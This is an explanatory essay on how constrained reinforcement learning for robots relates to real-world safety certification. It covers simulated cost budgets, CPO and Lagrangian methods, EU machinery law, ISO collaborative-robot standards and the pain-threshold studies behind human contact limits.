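# From simulated constraint satisfaction to certifiable safety of learning robots

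## Simulated constraints, safety claims and the steps between them

A learning robot moves at least partly according to a policy, which is a rule that a computer worked out by trial and error or from examples, rather than instructions an engineer wrote line by line. The policy is usually a neural network that maps what the robot senses at one moment to what it does next. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt at a task and adjusts the policy towards the attempts that scored well. Much of this training takes place in physics simulators, and some of it includes a numerical limit on simulated collisions or other unwanted events.

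Before such a robot can work beside people, it must meet a different kind of requirement under machinery law and safety standards: the risk of injury must be acceptably low when the machine is actually used. A policy that respects a limit in a simulator provides some evidence that the robot meets this requirement, but the strength of that evidence depends on several further assumptions, most of them about things outside the simulator.

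### Training an arm to hand over parts

One example is a robot arm with 30 kg of moving mass that picks up parts on a factory floor and hands them to a worker. Its policy runs at 50 Hz. In each 20-millisecond step, it takes in sensor readings, such as joint angles and an estimate of where the worker's hands are, and outputs a command for the motors. Each training episode lasts 10 seconds, or 500 steps.

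The simulator is a mathematical model of the arm and the worker. At each step the policy picks an action, and the simulator calculates where everything will be 20 milliseconds later and returns a reward and a cost. The reward is high when the part moves towards the worker's hand and arrives there. The cost is 1 if the arm touches the worker during that step and 0 if it does not. At first the policy acts more or less at random. After each batch of episodes, the learning algorithm changes the policy's network a little so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

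An arm trained on reward alone could learn to deliver parts quickly and bump into the worker whenever that saves time. To prevent this, the designer uses the safety cost and a budget, which is the highest average cost they will accept. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common form of the rule, in which the expected total safety cost must stay below a threshold fixed beforehand. The algorithm looks for the policy with the most reward among those that stay within the budget. Theorists call this a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP.

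In the handover example, an episode's cost can range from 0 to 500. A touch that lasts a fifth of a second adds 10, regardless of its force. Such counts are common in current research. *SAGE* (2026) tests a training method for human-robot collaboration in nine scenarios in the simulator Isaac Lab, with three carriers moving a shared load, and reports the number of collision steps per thousand steps. For the handover arm, a thousand steps would be two episodes.

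Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) argue in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that a robot learning on the job by reinforcement learning has to carry out undesirable actions to learn that they are undesirable, because it learns from penalties as well as rewards. Some of those actions will violate safety requirements, which is intolerable when a person is standing next to the robot. This is why the trial and error happens in a simulator, where an arm can hit a simulated head without hurting anyone.

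### Harm, hazard and risk

The vocabulary of machine safety was not developed for learning algorithms. Much of it comes from ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) general standard on machine design. In the draft of the next edition, ISO (2025) defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health", and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. These definitions are long-standing. *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (Warren Forensics, 2022) quotes the same ones from the edition already in print.

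The handover arm's moving mass is a hazard for as long as it moves. When the worker reaches towards it, this is a hazardous situation under the standard, because a person is now within range of the hazard. A bruised forearm or a crushed finger is harm. A touch does not always belong to the same category. It may break a finger or only brush a sleeve without the worker noticing, but the simulated cost per step is the same.

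The standards require risk to be tolerable (or "acceptable", a synonym), not zero. The ISO draft defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, judged by the current values of society and with the law as a minimum. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the limits on contact between people and robots, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) ask whether a system with a small but nonzero probability of harm can legitimately count as safe. They also point out that a person who suddenly runs into a stationary robot may be hurt even though the robot did nothing wrong. In the handover example, the cost would still penalize the policy for every step of that contact. For Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, safety depends on the environment, the task and what people do, as well as on the robot.

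ISO's 2025 revision of its industrial robot standard reflects this view in its terminology. Part 1 covers the robot alone, as partly completed machinery (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the "robot application", which is the robot together with its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment (ISO, 2025). Both parts drop the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative. Under the new definition, quoted by the automation component supplier IDEC, a collaborative application contains at least one collaborative task, meaning a portion of the robot's sequence during which the operator and the robot application are in the same safeguarded space.

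This matters for a learned policy because the same network can be used in many applications. ISO uses boxes of paper tissues and hot metal bolts as example payloads to illustrate how the level of risk can differ between applications of the same kind. An arm that hands over the tissues might run the same software as one that hands over the bolts.

ISO (2025) draws a related distinction between verification and validation in its draft vocabulary for robotics. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils its requirements, while validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. A developer can verify in a simulator that a policy keeps to its budget, but to validate the policy they need to know who will stand at the bench and what those people will do there.

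An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured, documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims and supports those with test reports, calculations and design records, so a critical reader can see which evidence supports each claim and where the support is weak.

### Who signs which statement

Several parties judge the safety of a machine, and they put their names to different things. In the European Union the rules are about to change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, the roles around the handover arm look like this:

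| Party | Document | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the robot arm | Declaration of incorporation | The arm, as partly completed machinery, meets the requirements relevant to it; nobody may put it into service until the finished machine conforms |
| Integrator who builds the full application and supplies it under its own name | Declaration of conformity | The application demonstrably fulfils the applicable health and safety requirements, and the signatory takes responsibility for that |
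| Independent test body ("notified body"), where the procedure involves type examination | Type-examination certificate | The technical design meets the applicable requirements |
| Market surveillance authority | No routine approval in advance; findings and orders if it suspects a risk | The product does or does not comply, and what the company must correct |

The table lists the integrator as a manufacturer because the regulation defines a manufacturer as anyone who makes a machine and either markets it or puts it into service for their own use. For many machines, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself, and no outside body reviews the design beforehand. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. A worker leaning across the arm's path to catch a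 dropped part would be a fair example.

These documents concern machines and requirements, and none of them declares a policy safe. Even after a correct declaration, an authority that finds a product compliant but still dangerous must require the company to act.

Control researchers use the word "certified" in a different sense, which causes some confusion. *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a learned policy for handing objects over and calls it certified because it satisfies a Lyapunov condition, a mathematical test that the motion settles instead of diverging. On real hardware, the certified policy completed the handover, while a version without the condition followed unstable paths that led to unsafe behaviour, including collisions. This result would be useful to an assessor, but it concerns a mathematical property of a controller,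 whereas a type-examination certificate records an outside body's conclusion about a machine's design.

### Two statements and five premises

A developer who has trained the handover policy successfully can make what may be called the simulation statement:

> The policy's expected simulated cost is below the budget.

The integrator, the test body and the worker want grounds for the safety statement:

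> This application is acceptably safe for these people in this use.

The simulation statement is about a policy's average count of touches, while the safety statement is about the risk of injury to particular people in an application. Anyone who argues from the first to the second has to defend at least five premises.

1. The cost measures harm. In the example it measures time in contact. A blow to the temple that lasts a tenth of a second costs 5, while a hand that rests against the slowly moving arm for two seconds costs 100. If the arm drives a part into the worker's ribs without touching the worker itself, the cost is 0.

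2. The simulator matches reality. The real arm has friction, worn joints and sensor delays that the model may get wrong. The worker is harder still to model, because people reach in early, turn round to talk and change their habits once they trust a machine. Engineers call the mismatch the sim-to-real gap.

3. The tests are numerous enough. An expected cost is an average over every episode that could occur, and a tester only ever sees some of them. A worker who takes a thousand parts a day, 250 days a year, goes through 250,000 handovers. A thousand clean trials reveal little about an accident that happens once in a hundred thousand.

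4. The design covers faults. Unless someone programs failures into it, the simulated arm has a camera that never freezes and brakes that always hold. A policy can keep to its budget perfectly and the arm can still injure someone because a cable breaks. Protection against this usually comes from safety functions, such as a monitored speed limit, that work whether or not the policy behaves.

5. The argument meets the legal requirement. The law asks for a risk assessment, for protective measures in a set order of priority and for technical documentation. A sound engineering argument that leaves these out does not entitle anyone to sign a declaration.

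The premise about harm is the one research papers most often take for granted, sometimes with good reason. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) discusses robots and vehicles that move among pedestrians, and in its example safety means limiting the chance of a physical collision. That definition is sensible where every contact is an accident, but it fits less well at a workbench where a person and a robot arm hold the same object several times a minute.

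Better training helps with only part of this. If the developer reduces the simulated cost to zero, there is less doubt about what the cost measures, because an arm that never touches anyone can do harm only through the part it carries or something it drops. But the simulator may be as wrong as before, and the camera is no less likely to freeze. Mathematical guarantees have a similar limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reasonably calls their absence a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning where safety is critical, but a guarantee on the expected cost strengthens only the claim about the simulation. The rest of the safety argument still has to be made.

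### Robotic co-workers in 2014

Eder and colleagues had described much of this by 2014, when ISO's first specification for collaborative applications, ISO/TS 15066, was still a draft. Their position paper has no experiments and, they say, raises more questions than it answers. It starts with the barriers that factories traditionally used to keep people away from robots. It was enough to show that the barrier worked, which is usually far easier than showing that the robot behind it is safe. A co-worker robot has no barrier, so the assessor has to examine the robot, the task and the workplace.

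The draft specification assumed that all of these exist in finished form before the system goes into use, and that experts can foresee every hazardous condition. A robot that learns a new task from the worker on the spot fits neither assumption. Eder and colleagues saw a "considerable gap" between what assurance methods could handle and what such robots would do. A safe demonstration does not solve the problem either. They point to an earlier experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person, but moved its hand quite differently because its hand and grip were different. A safety assessment of the demonstrated movement might therefore not apply to the learned one.

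They also considered having a virtual human teach a virtual robot, then transferring what it learned to the real machine. They thought a safety assessment could reasonably begin in simulation, with only the behaviours that passed it reaching the real robot, provided that the models of the robot, the person and the workplace were accurate enough. They had most doubts about modelling the person, because the proposal they were discussing would have needed a new model for each human the robot worked with. The force, duration and location of contact also vary between people, and they suggested that a robot might need a calibration phase with each operator.

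One of their objections applies less to the handover arm if its policy stops learning before installation, because the assessor can then examine a finished system, which isn't possible with a robot that learns at the bench. The demand for an accurate model of the worker still applies in full. Their main proposal was to make safety part of the learning process itself, for instance by steering the robot towards actions that satisfy the safety requirements. They also thought that some of the assurance might have to move to run time, and drew on an earlier idea called "just-in-time certification", in which a monitor compares what a system is doing with its safety requirements and blocks violations. Such a monitor only has to check the robot's current behaviour, not the huge number of behaviours it might show. They did not discuss how many virtual handovers a policy would have to pass before an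 assessor could rely on the result.

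## What a cost constraint guarantees inside the simulator

If training has brought the handover policy's expected simulated cost below its budget, the guarantee for the simulated worker depends on how the algorithm enforced the budget and how the cost is distributed across episodes.

### The constrained problem

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as an optimisation problem. With R(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected cost and d for the budget, it reads:

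> maximise R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
>
> subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, and E is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later steps count for less. Some versions drop it and add up the costs of a fixed-length episode, as the handover example does.

With a finite number of states and a known model of how actions change them, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. That isn't practical for an arm with continuous joint angles and a neural network policy, so the algorithms improve the policy gradually from samples.

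### Lagrangian methods

The simplest way to discourage contact is to subtract the cost from the reward at a fixed weight. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), object that nobody can work out beforehand which weight produces which level of safety. If the weight is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Lagrangian methods adjust the weight, λ, during training. They look for a solution to

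> max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts against reward. In each round of training, the algorithm runs the current policy to estimate its average reward and cost, then changes the policy slightly to increase reward minus λ times cost. It then raises λ if the average cost was over the budget, or lowers it (never below zero) if the cost was under. If the handover arm has a budget of 1 step of contact and the last batch averaged 4, λ rises and the arm learns to move more cautiously. Once the average falls below 1, λ falls and the arm speeds up again.

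For ordinary CMDPs, this approach has good theoretical support. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the penalized problem and the constrained problem have the same best value (a zero duality gap), provided that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. But the penalty increases only after the cost has exceeded the budget, so policies can violate the constraint during training. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe violations and oscillation as familiar problems with these methods. Oscillation in a simulator hurts nobody, but a developer who stops training at an arbitrary point has to measure the resulting policy's cost before claiming that it meets the constraint.

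### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. A new policy's cost can't be measured until the policy runs, so CPO predicts it from data that the old policy collected.

CPO first estimates each action's cost advantage, which is how much more (or less) future cost the action leads to than the old policy's usual behaviour. It uses these advantages to predict the reward and cost of similar policies. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the predictions as first-order approximations, meaning that their value and slope are correct at the old policy. They become less reliable further from that policy, so CPO searches only a "trust region" of policies that choose actions in nearly the same way. It measures how much two policies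 differ by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Among the policies in this region whose predicted cost is within the budget, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward, then repeats the process from that policy.

The prediction can still be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong, where k is the largest KL divergence allowed:

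> C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2k) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres and colleagues ran CPO as a comparison with k = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which permits an overshoot of about 1,400 times ε. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below roughly 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would satisfy the constraint exactly, but set it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical.

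### Four different guarantees

Both methods aim to limit an expected total cost. Researchers also use the word "safe" for three other properties. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. A peak-cost constraint limits the highest cost in any single step. The strictest requirement is that no violation ever happens from any permitted starting state. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define safety in this last sense, as forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set stays there for all time.

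Two handover policies can have the same expected cost but very different worst episodes. Under the gentle policy, the robot touches the worker for one step in every episode. Under the crushing policy, it touches nobody in 99 episodes out of 100, but in the remaining one it traps the worker's hand against the bench for 100 steps, or two seconds. If each step of contact has a cost of 1, the crushing policy's expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as the gentle policy's.

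| Measure | Gentle policy | Crushing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of any contact in an episode | 100% | 1% |
| Highest cost in a single step | 1 | 1 |
| Contact ever happens | Yes | Yes |

Both policies satisfy a budget of 1. A chance constraint of 5% is worse, since the crushing policy satisfies it and the gentle one doesn't. A peak-cost constraint doesn't separate them either, because each step of contact has a cost of 1 regardless of force. Requiring no contact rules out both policies, along with any light touch a handover might need.

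Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that an expected total cost treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal, which can lead to riskier behaviour. They propose a measure for use during training that counts consecutive costly steps. The longest contact is 1 step for the gentle policy and 100 for the crushing one, so it correctly ranks the crushing policy as worse. But the measure is also an expectation, and if it averages the longest contact over all episodes, it gives 1 for both policies.

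Peak costs create a problem for Lagrangian methods. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues show this with an example that has a single working state. One action ends the episode, with a reward of 4 and no cost. The other earns 8, costs 0.5 and lets the episode continue. The discount factor is 0.9 and the expected peak cost must stay at or below 0.4. The best permitted policy takes the costly action 80% of the time and earns 25.7 on average, but no price leads to it. If λ is below 152, always taking the costly action looks best, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 152, never taking it looks best, which earns only 4. (The published proof has a sign error at this point, but the result survives the correction.)

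The same example shows that a policy can satisfy a limit on the expected peak cost and still exceed that limit in most episodes. The best permitted policy incurs a cost of 0.5, above the limit of 0.4, in 80% of episodes.

Proofs that a system never leaves its safe set usually rely on a barrier function, a function of the state that separates safe states from unsafe ones. Designers can build one into training or into a separate safety filter that corrects the policy's commands. Kushwaha and Biron list several open problems with these methods. For example, a filter can leave the robot with no permitted action, and the methods are hard to use on robots with many joints or incomplete sensor information.

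### Safety Gym and a budget of 25

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released with their 2019 paper, did more than any other benchmark to establish the expected-cost version. In its simulated rooms, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The robot is a simple point, a small car or a four-legged "Doggo". Depending on the room, it must avoid hazardous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes with every episode. By default, any step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, whatever the type of interaction.

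In Safety Gym, the experimenter sets the budget. Hazra and colleagues set it at 25 for 1,000-step episodes in Safety Gymnasium, a later version. A policy can meet this budget by taking 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or by staying in contact throughout 2.5% of its episodes. At the same rate, the handover arm could touch the worker for a quarter of a second in each ten-second handover.

Ray and colleagues defended summing costs by saying that equal sums typically correspond to equal risk. This is reasonable for a robot that strays into marked areas on a floor, but clearly wrong for the gentle and crushing policies.

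They also found that CPO, which has a bound on every update, kept to the cost budget much less well than a method without one. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with no safety constraint as the baseline and averaged the results over 18 environments. CPO earned 78% of PPO's reward but still had 59% of its excess cost. PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, the method without the bound, had under 3% of the baseline's excess cost but earned only 24% of its reward.

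Other researchers have since built on Safety Gym. *GUARD* (2023), for example, adds more algorithms, robots, tasks and types of constraint.

### From a budget to a probability

An expected-cost constraint can guarantee a low probability of violation if the budget is small enough. Mestres and colleagues prove this in an appendix. Suppose an episode has N steps and the permitted probability of any violation is p. Each unsafe step costs 1, and the allowance per step is p/N, so the budget for the whole episode is p.

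1. The probability that at least one step is unsafe is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. This is the union bound. The sum counts an episode several times if it has several unsafe steps, so it can only be too high.
2. That sum equals the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode.
3. The constraint keeps the expected number at or below p. The probability of any violation is therefore at most p.

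For the handover arm, with 500 steps and a permitted probability of 10%, the allowance is 0.0002 per step, or 0.1 unsafe steps per episode. A budget of 25 is 250 times too large for this purpose.

A policy that meets the cost budget also meets the chance constraint, but the reverse isn't always true. The crushing policy has a 1% chance of contact, so it easily meets a 10% chance constraint, but its expected cost of 1 is ten times the budget that the proof requires. The method is conservative in rejecting this policy, which is useful here because long contacts add more cost than short ones.

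Paternain and colleagues proved this version in 2023 for costs without discounting. Mestres and colleagues extend it to discounted costs, where the guarantee is weaker. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe step at the end of a 500-step episode counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, so a policy can stay within the discounted budget while acting unsafely late in the episode. Their formula accounts for this by raising the bound on the probability. With the settings from their experiments, the bound is about 3 for their humanoid robot and about 115 for their drone. Since no probability can exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for either robot.

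As a remedy, they propose shrinking the allowance by the same factor (about 30 for the humanoid), but their experiments use the original allowance. They kept the discount because it worked better in practice. This may be partly because their program estimates the cost by adding it up over stretches of 24 or 32 steps that can start anywhere in an episode, so late violations don't fade as they do in the theorem.

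### A humanoid and a drone

The training algorithm in the paper, RSGF-RL, uses ordinary PPO to propose each change to the policy. It then estimates the safety cost and how the change would affect it, and uses these estimates to check whether the change satisfies a safety condition. If it does, the algorithm applies the change. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest change that satisfies the condition. A second theorem shows that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe stays nearly safe throughout training, and one that starts out unsafe improves until it is nearly safe. How close the policy is to safe depends on errors in the estimates.

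Mestres and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and a Crazyflie, a small drone. The humanoid's simulated episodes happen to match the handover arm's, with ten seconds at 50 decisions per second. It learned three movements:

- In walking, its base had to stay at least 0.67 m above the ground without tilting too far, and its centre of pressure had to stay within the area supported by its feet.
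- In squatting, the base had to stay at least 0.4 m up.
- In crawling, the base and head had to stay below 0.2 m. Training began with a looser limit of 0.3 m.

The drone flew to a target that moved every five seconds, in an arena where some obstacles moved at random and others headed towards the drone. It had to stay 0.1 m away from obstacles and the arena's edge. The permitted probability of violation was 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. Training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall learning, so the policies were trained on a smoothed version of the per-step cost.

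The paper compares the methods by the fraction of episodes with at least one violation, plotted over training and averaged over five runs. This is the right quantity for a chance constraint. In walking, RSGF-RL had far fewer violations than plain PPO and ended up with a similar reward. In squatting and crawling, it respected the height limits, while plain PPO did not. In squatting, RSGF-RL was also safer than CPO and got a higher reward, and it was safer than PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier at about the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty was weighted correctly, but the right weight depended heavily on the task. For the drone, RSGF-RL kept violations low throughout training, whereas PPO with safety penalties gave up safety for reward, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

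The policies then ran on the real robots without further training. To prepare them, the simulator had randomly varied conditions such as friction, drag and command delays. The real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena. These tests show that the learned behaviour can work outside the simulator, but the paper doesn't report the number of hardware trials or their violation rate, so they don't show that either robot met its 10% or 5% limit.

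Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments violate some of the theorems' assumptions. They ran fewer simulated episodes per update than the safety theorem requires, and their step sizes were too large for the convergence theorem. The required number of episodes grows with the number of policy parameters, and the squatting network has more than 160,000 in its hidden layers alone. Their estimates of cost and reward are also biased, and they have no tight bound on the bias. The analysis only partly covers the changing height limit in the crawling task. They add that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The evidence that these policies are safe is therefore the violation rate measured in simulation, and the theorems mainly explain why the method is sensible.

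Even a proven limit of 10% would be far too high for contact with people. With ten-second episodes, a robot working continuously could violate the constraint in 36 episodes an hour.

### Other results from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmark results are better than those of 2019 but still uneven. Hazra and colleagues developed IP3O, an algorithm that gives the policy a small bonus for staying within the cost budget and gradually turns the bonus into a penalty as the cost goes over. They compared it with eight constrained methods, including CPO and PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, in three families of simulated tasks, always with a budget of 25. IP3O had the lowest violations overall in two of the families. In the third, Safety Gymnasium, where Hazra and colleagues chose a setting that favours reward over safety, it was slightly behind the best method and frequently broke the constraint. Two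 of the other methods earned more reward there but never found a policy that met the budget. In Bullet Safety Gymnasium, one of the two families where IP3O did best, most of the algorithms struggled to find a consistently safe policy because their training oscillated near the limit.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested peak-cost constraints on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. At each stage, their method works on whichever is further from its target, the reward or the constraint. They varied gravity to imitate errors in the simulator. On the cart, their policy had a peak cost of zero under changed gravity, while a standard Lagrangian policy trained under normal gravity broke the limit. On the cheetah, all the methods kept to the limit during training, so the difference appeared only when gravity changed.

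Some work also aims to keep a robot safe while it learns on real hardware. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that generates many plausible models of how the robot moves and accepts a policy only if it meets the cost budget in all of them. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, there is a high probability that every policy used during learning stays within the budget. In two simulated tasks, the method stayed within the budget throughout learning, while a version that checked only the average model did not.

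Vignola and colleagues also tried a neural network version, which the proof does not cover, on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. This version started from recordings of earlier real drives, then improved its reward while staying within the cost limit in three separate runs. The guarantee still concerns the expected total cost, and they leave safety in every state to future work.

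### What the cost leaves out

For the race car, Vignola and colleagues defined the cost as the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so a hard crash had a higher cost than a light bump. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues defined the cheetah's cost as the amount by which its strongest motor command exceeded a threshold. Costs like these make a peak limit meaningful, because if the cost can only be 0 or 1, the limit either forbids all contact or allows any contact.

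The handover arm's 30 kg of moving mass carries 0.15 joules of kinetic energy at 0.1 metres per second and 15 joules at 1 metre per second. A contact indicator equals 1 at each step of contact, whatever the speed. Its value is also the same whether the arm hits an elbow or an eye, and whether it is holding a foam block or a screwdriver. The learning algorithm has no other information about harm, so it can't correct for these differences. If a faster movement earns more reward and shortens the contact, training may even favour the harder blow.

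Ray and colleagues discuss a related objection, that constraints only move the problem of describing good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They answer that programs can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and that a cost for striking a person would be useful whatever the robot is building. This is plausible for a robot that should never touch anyone, but for an arm that hands objects to people, someone first has to decide which touches count as striking.

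Replacing the indicator with kinetic energy would fix only part of the problem, since the same energy does different damage through a padded surface than through a sharp edge. A better cost would use the force and pressure on each part of the body. The simulator would then have to calculate both accurately, and the designer would need a separate limit for each body part, based on what people can tolerate.

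## How much contact a human body can bear

In 2016, ISO published contact limits for a list of body parts in ISO/TS 15066, its specification for collaborative applications of industrial robots. The limits are part of a protective method called power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below set values. A designer could easily copy those values into a simulated cost, but whether the cost would measure harm depends on where the values came from and which people they describe.

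The list treats clamping and impact separately. In clamping (quasi-static contact), the robot presses a body part against something solid, so the body part cannot move away. In an impact (transient contact), the body part can recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second. Each kind of contact has a force limit in newtons (N) and a pressure limit in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²). Ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

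Force and pressure both matter because contact can hurt in two ways. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that a few strong nerve signals from one spot can cause pain, and so can many weak signals from a wide area, because the signals add up in the spinal cord. With p for the pressure limit, F for the force limit and A for the contact area, the permitted force is

> p × A, for areas small enough that this stays below F
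>
> F, for all larger areas

Nobody knows the area at which one rule gives way to the other, so an assessor has to check both limits.

### A literature search, a pain study and a factor of two

The earliest limits came from records of past injuries. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a web page of the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the insurers' research institute searched the literature and databases for injuries caused by external mechanical loads. It used them to set initial limits for every region of a simple body model and issued the limits as recommendations in 2009.

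DGUV then commissioned measurements at the University of Mainz, where researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* explains that they held each volunteer rigidly in a test frame, with aids such as vacuum mattresses. They used pressure algometry, slowly pushing a small probe into the skin until the person signaled that the pressure had become painful.

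The Mainz study used a small, angular probe, so it supplied pressure limits for clamping but could not show how people respond to a broad surface or a blow. For those cases the specification uses estimates from the literature. Its limits for impact are twice those for clamping, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one. Behrens and Pliske note that most of the published limits were provisional, since no complete set of verified values existed at the time. KAN (2014), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, had asked the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg to review all the limits published since 1945 and identify the research still needed.

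Accounts differ on whether the limits mark pain or injury. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, read the specification as forbidding any unintended contact beyond the onset of pain. According to DGUV, the permitted severity is either the pain threshold or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise, depending on the risk of collision. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, describe the impact forces as injury limits. The accounts probably differ because the clamping pressures come from a pain study, while the forces come at least partly from injury data.

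Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes the specification's methods and limits for both kinds of contact unchanged in its Annex M, and they treat the two documents as interchangeable on this point. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions chapter by chapter and says the new Part 2 incorporates the specification partially, which could still include the unchanged limits. DGUV has submitted newer measurements to the standards committees for a later revision.

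### 112 volunteers, an algometer and a pendulum

Those newer measurements come mainly from Magdeburg, where Behrens and colleagues tested 112 adults in five groups of 11 to 41 people between 2015 and 2019. The study covered 28 of the 29 body locations on the standard's list, leaving out the neck muscle, though no volunteer went through every test.

For clamping, an operator turned a hand crank that drove a probe into the body at one millimetre per second. When the volunteer felt slight pain, they pressed a hand-held switch and the probe sprang back. For impact, the researchers used a pendulum with a mass of about 6.5 or 16.5 kg. They released it from higher each time, raising the speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second (0.01 for the head), until the volunteer said "stop". The threshold lay somewhere between the last two impacts, so they took the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and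 headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles in advance.

Each machine carried one of two contact pieces. Tests with the "semi-sharp" piece, an aluminium block 14 mm square with rounded edges, gave pressure limits. Tests with the blunt piece, a foam disc 30 mm across, gave force limits. From about 29,000 observations, Behrens and colleagues proposed new limits, some of which appear below.

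| Place | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Clamping force (N) | Impact pressure (N/cm²) | Impact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Jaw muscle | 40 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Abdomen | 50 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Upper arm (deltoid) | 70 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Palm | 60 | 150 | 280 | 330 |
| Back of the hand | 170 | 150 | 470 | 250 |
| Thigh | 70 | 140 | 160 | 200 |

People tolerate nearly five times as much impact force on the palm as on the jaw. Doubling the clamping limit to get the impact limit is about right on average, since the impact limit for blunt contact averaged 1.8 times the clamping limit across the body. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, and at the deltoid it was only about 1.2, so doubling the limit there sets it far too high.

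### What the 75th percentile means at the temple

To turn scattered pain thresholds into a limit, Behrens and colleagues fitted a log-logistic distribution, a bell-like curve on a logarithmic scale that matched most of their samples best. For places where men and women do not differ clearly, the share of people whose pain threshold is at or below a force y is

> share = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln y − β₀) / α))

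The parameter β₀ fixes the middle of the distribution and α its spread. Solving for y gives the force at which a chosen share q of the group has reached its threshold:

> y = exp(β₀ + α × ln(q / (1 − q)))

For a blunt impact on the temple, the fitted values are β₀ = 4.12 and α = 0.35. At q = 0.75, the last logarithm is ln 3, or 1.10, so y is exp(4.50), about 90 N.

| Share of the group already reporting slight pain | Force at the temple |
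|---|---|
| 5% | 22 N |
| 25% | 42 N |
| 50% | 62 N |
| 75% | 90 N |
| 95% | 173 N |

The proposed limit is the 75th percentile of the forces at which people begin to feel pain. A person at that percentile is less sensitive than three quarters of the group, so when the robot reaches the limit, about three in four people already feel slight pain.

Behrens and colleagues confirm this reading when they say that their limits reflect "the pain threshold of the 75th percentile", a percentile they chose because the standard's clamping pressures also use it. Zimmermann's DGUV slides, *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications* (2024), give the same percentile of the pain threshold as the load limit. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that contact must not go beyond the onset of pain. A limit that kept 95% of people below their pain threshold would be 22 N at the temple, a quarter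 of the proposed value.

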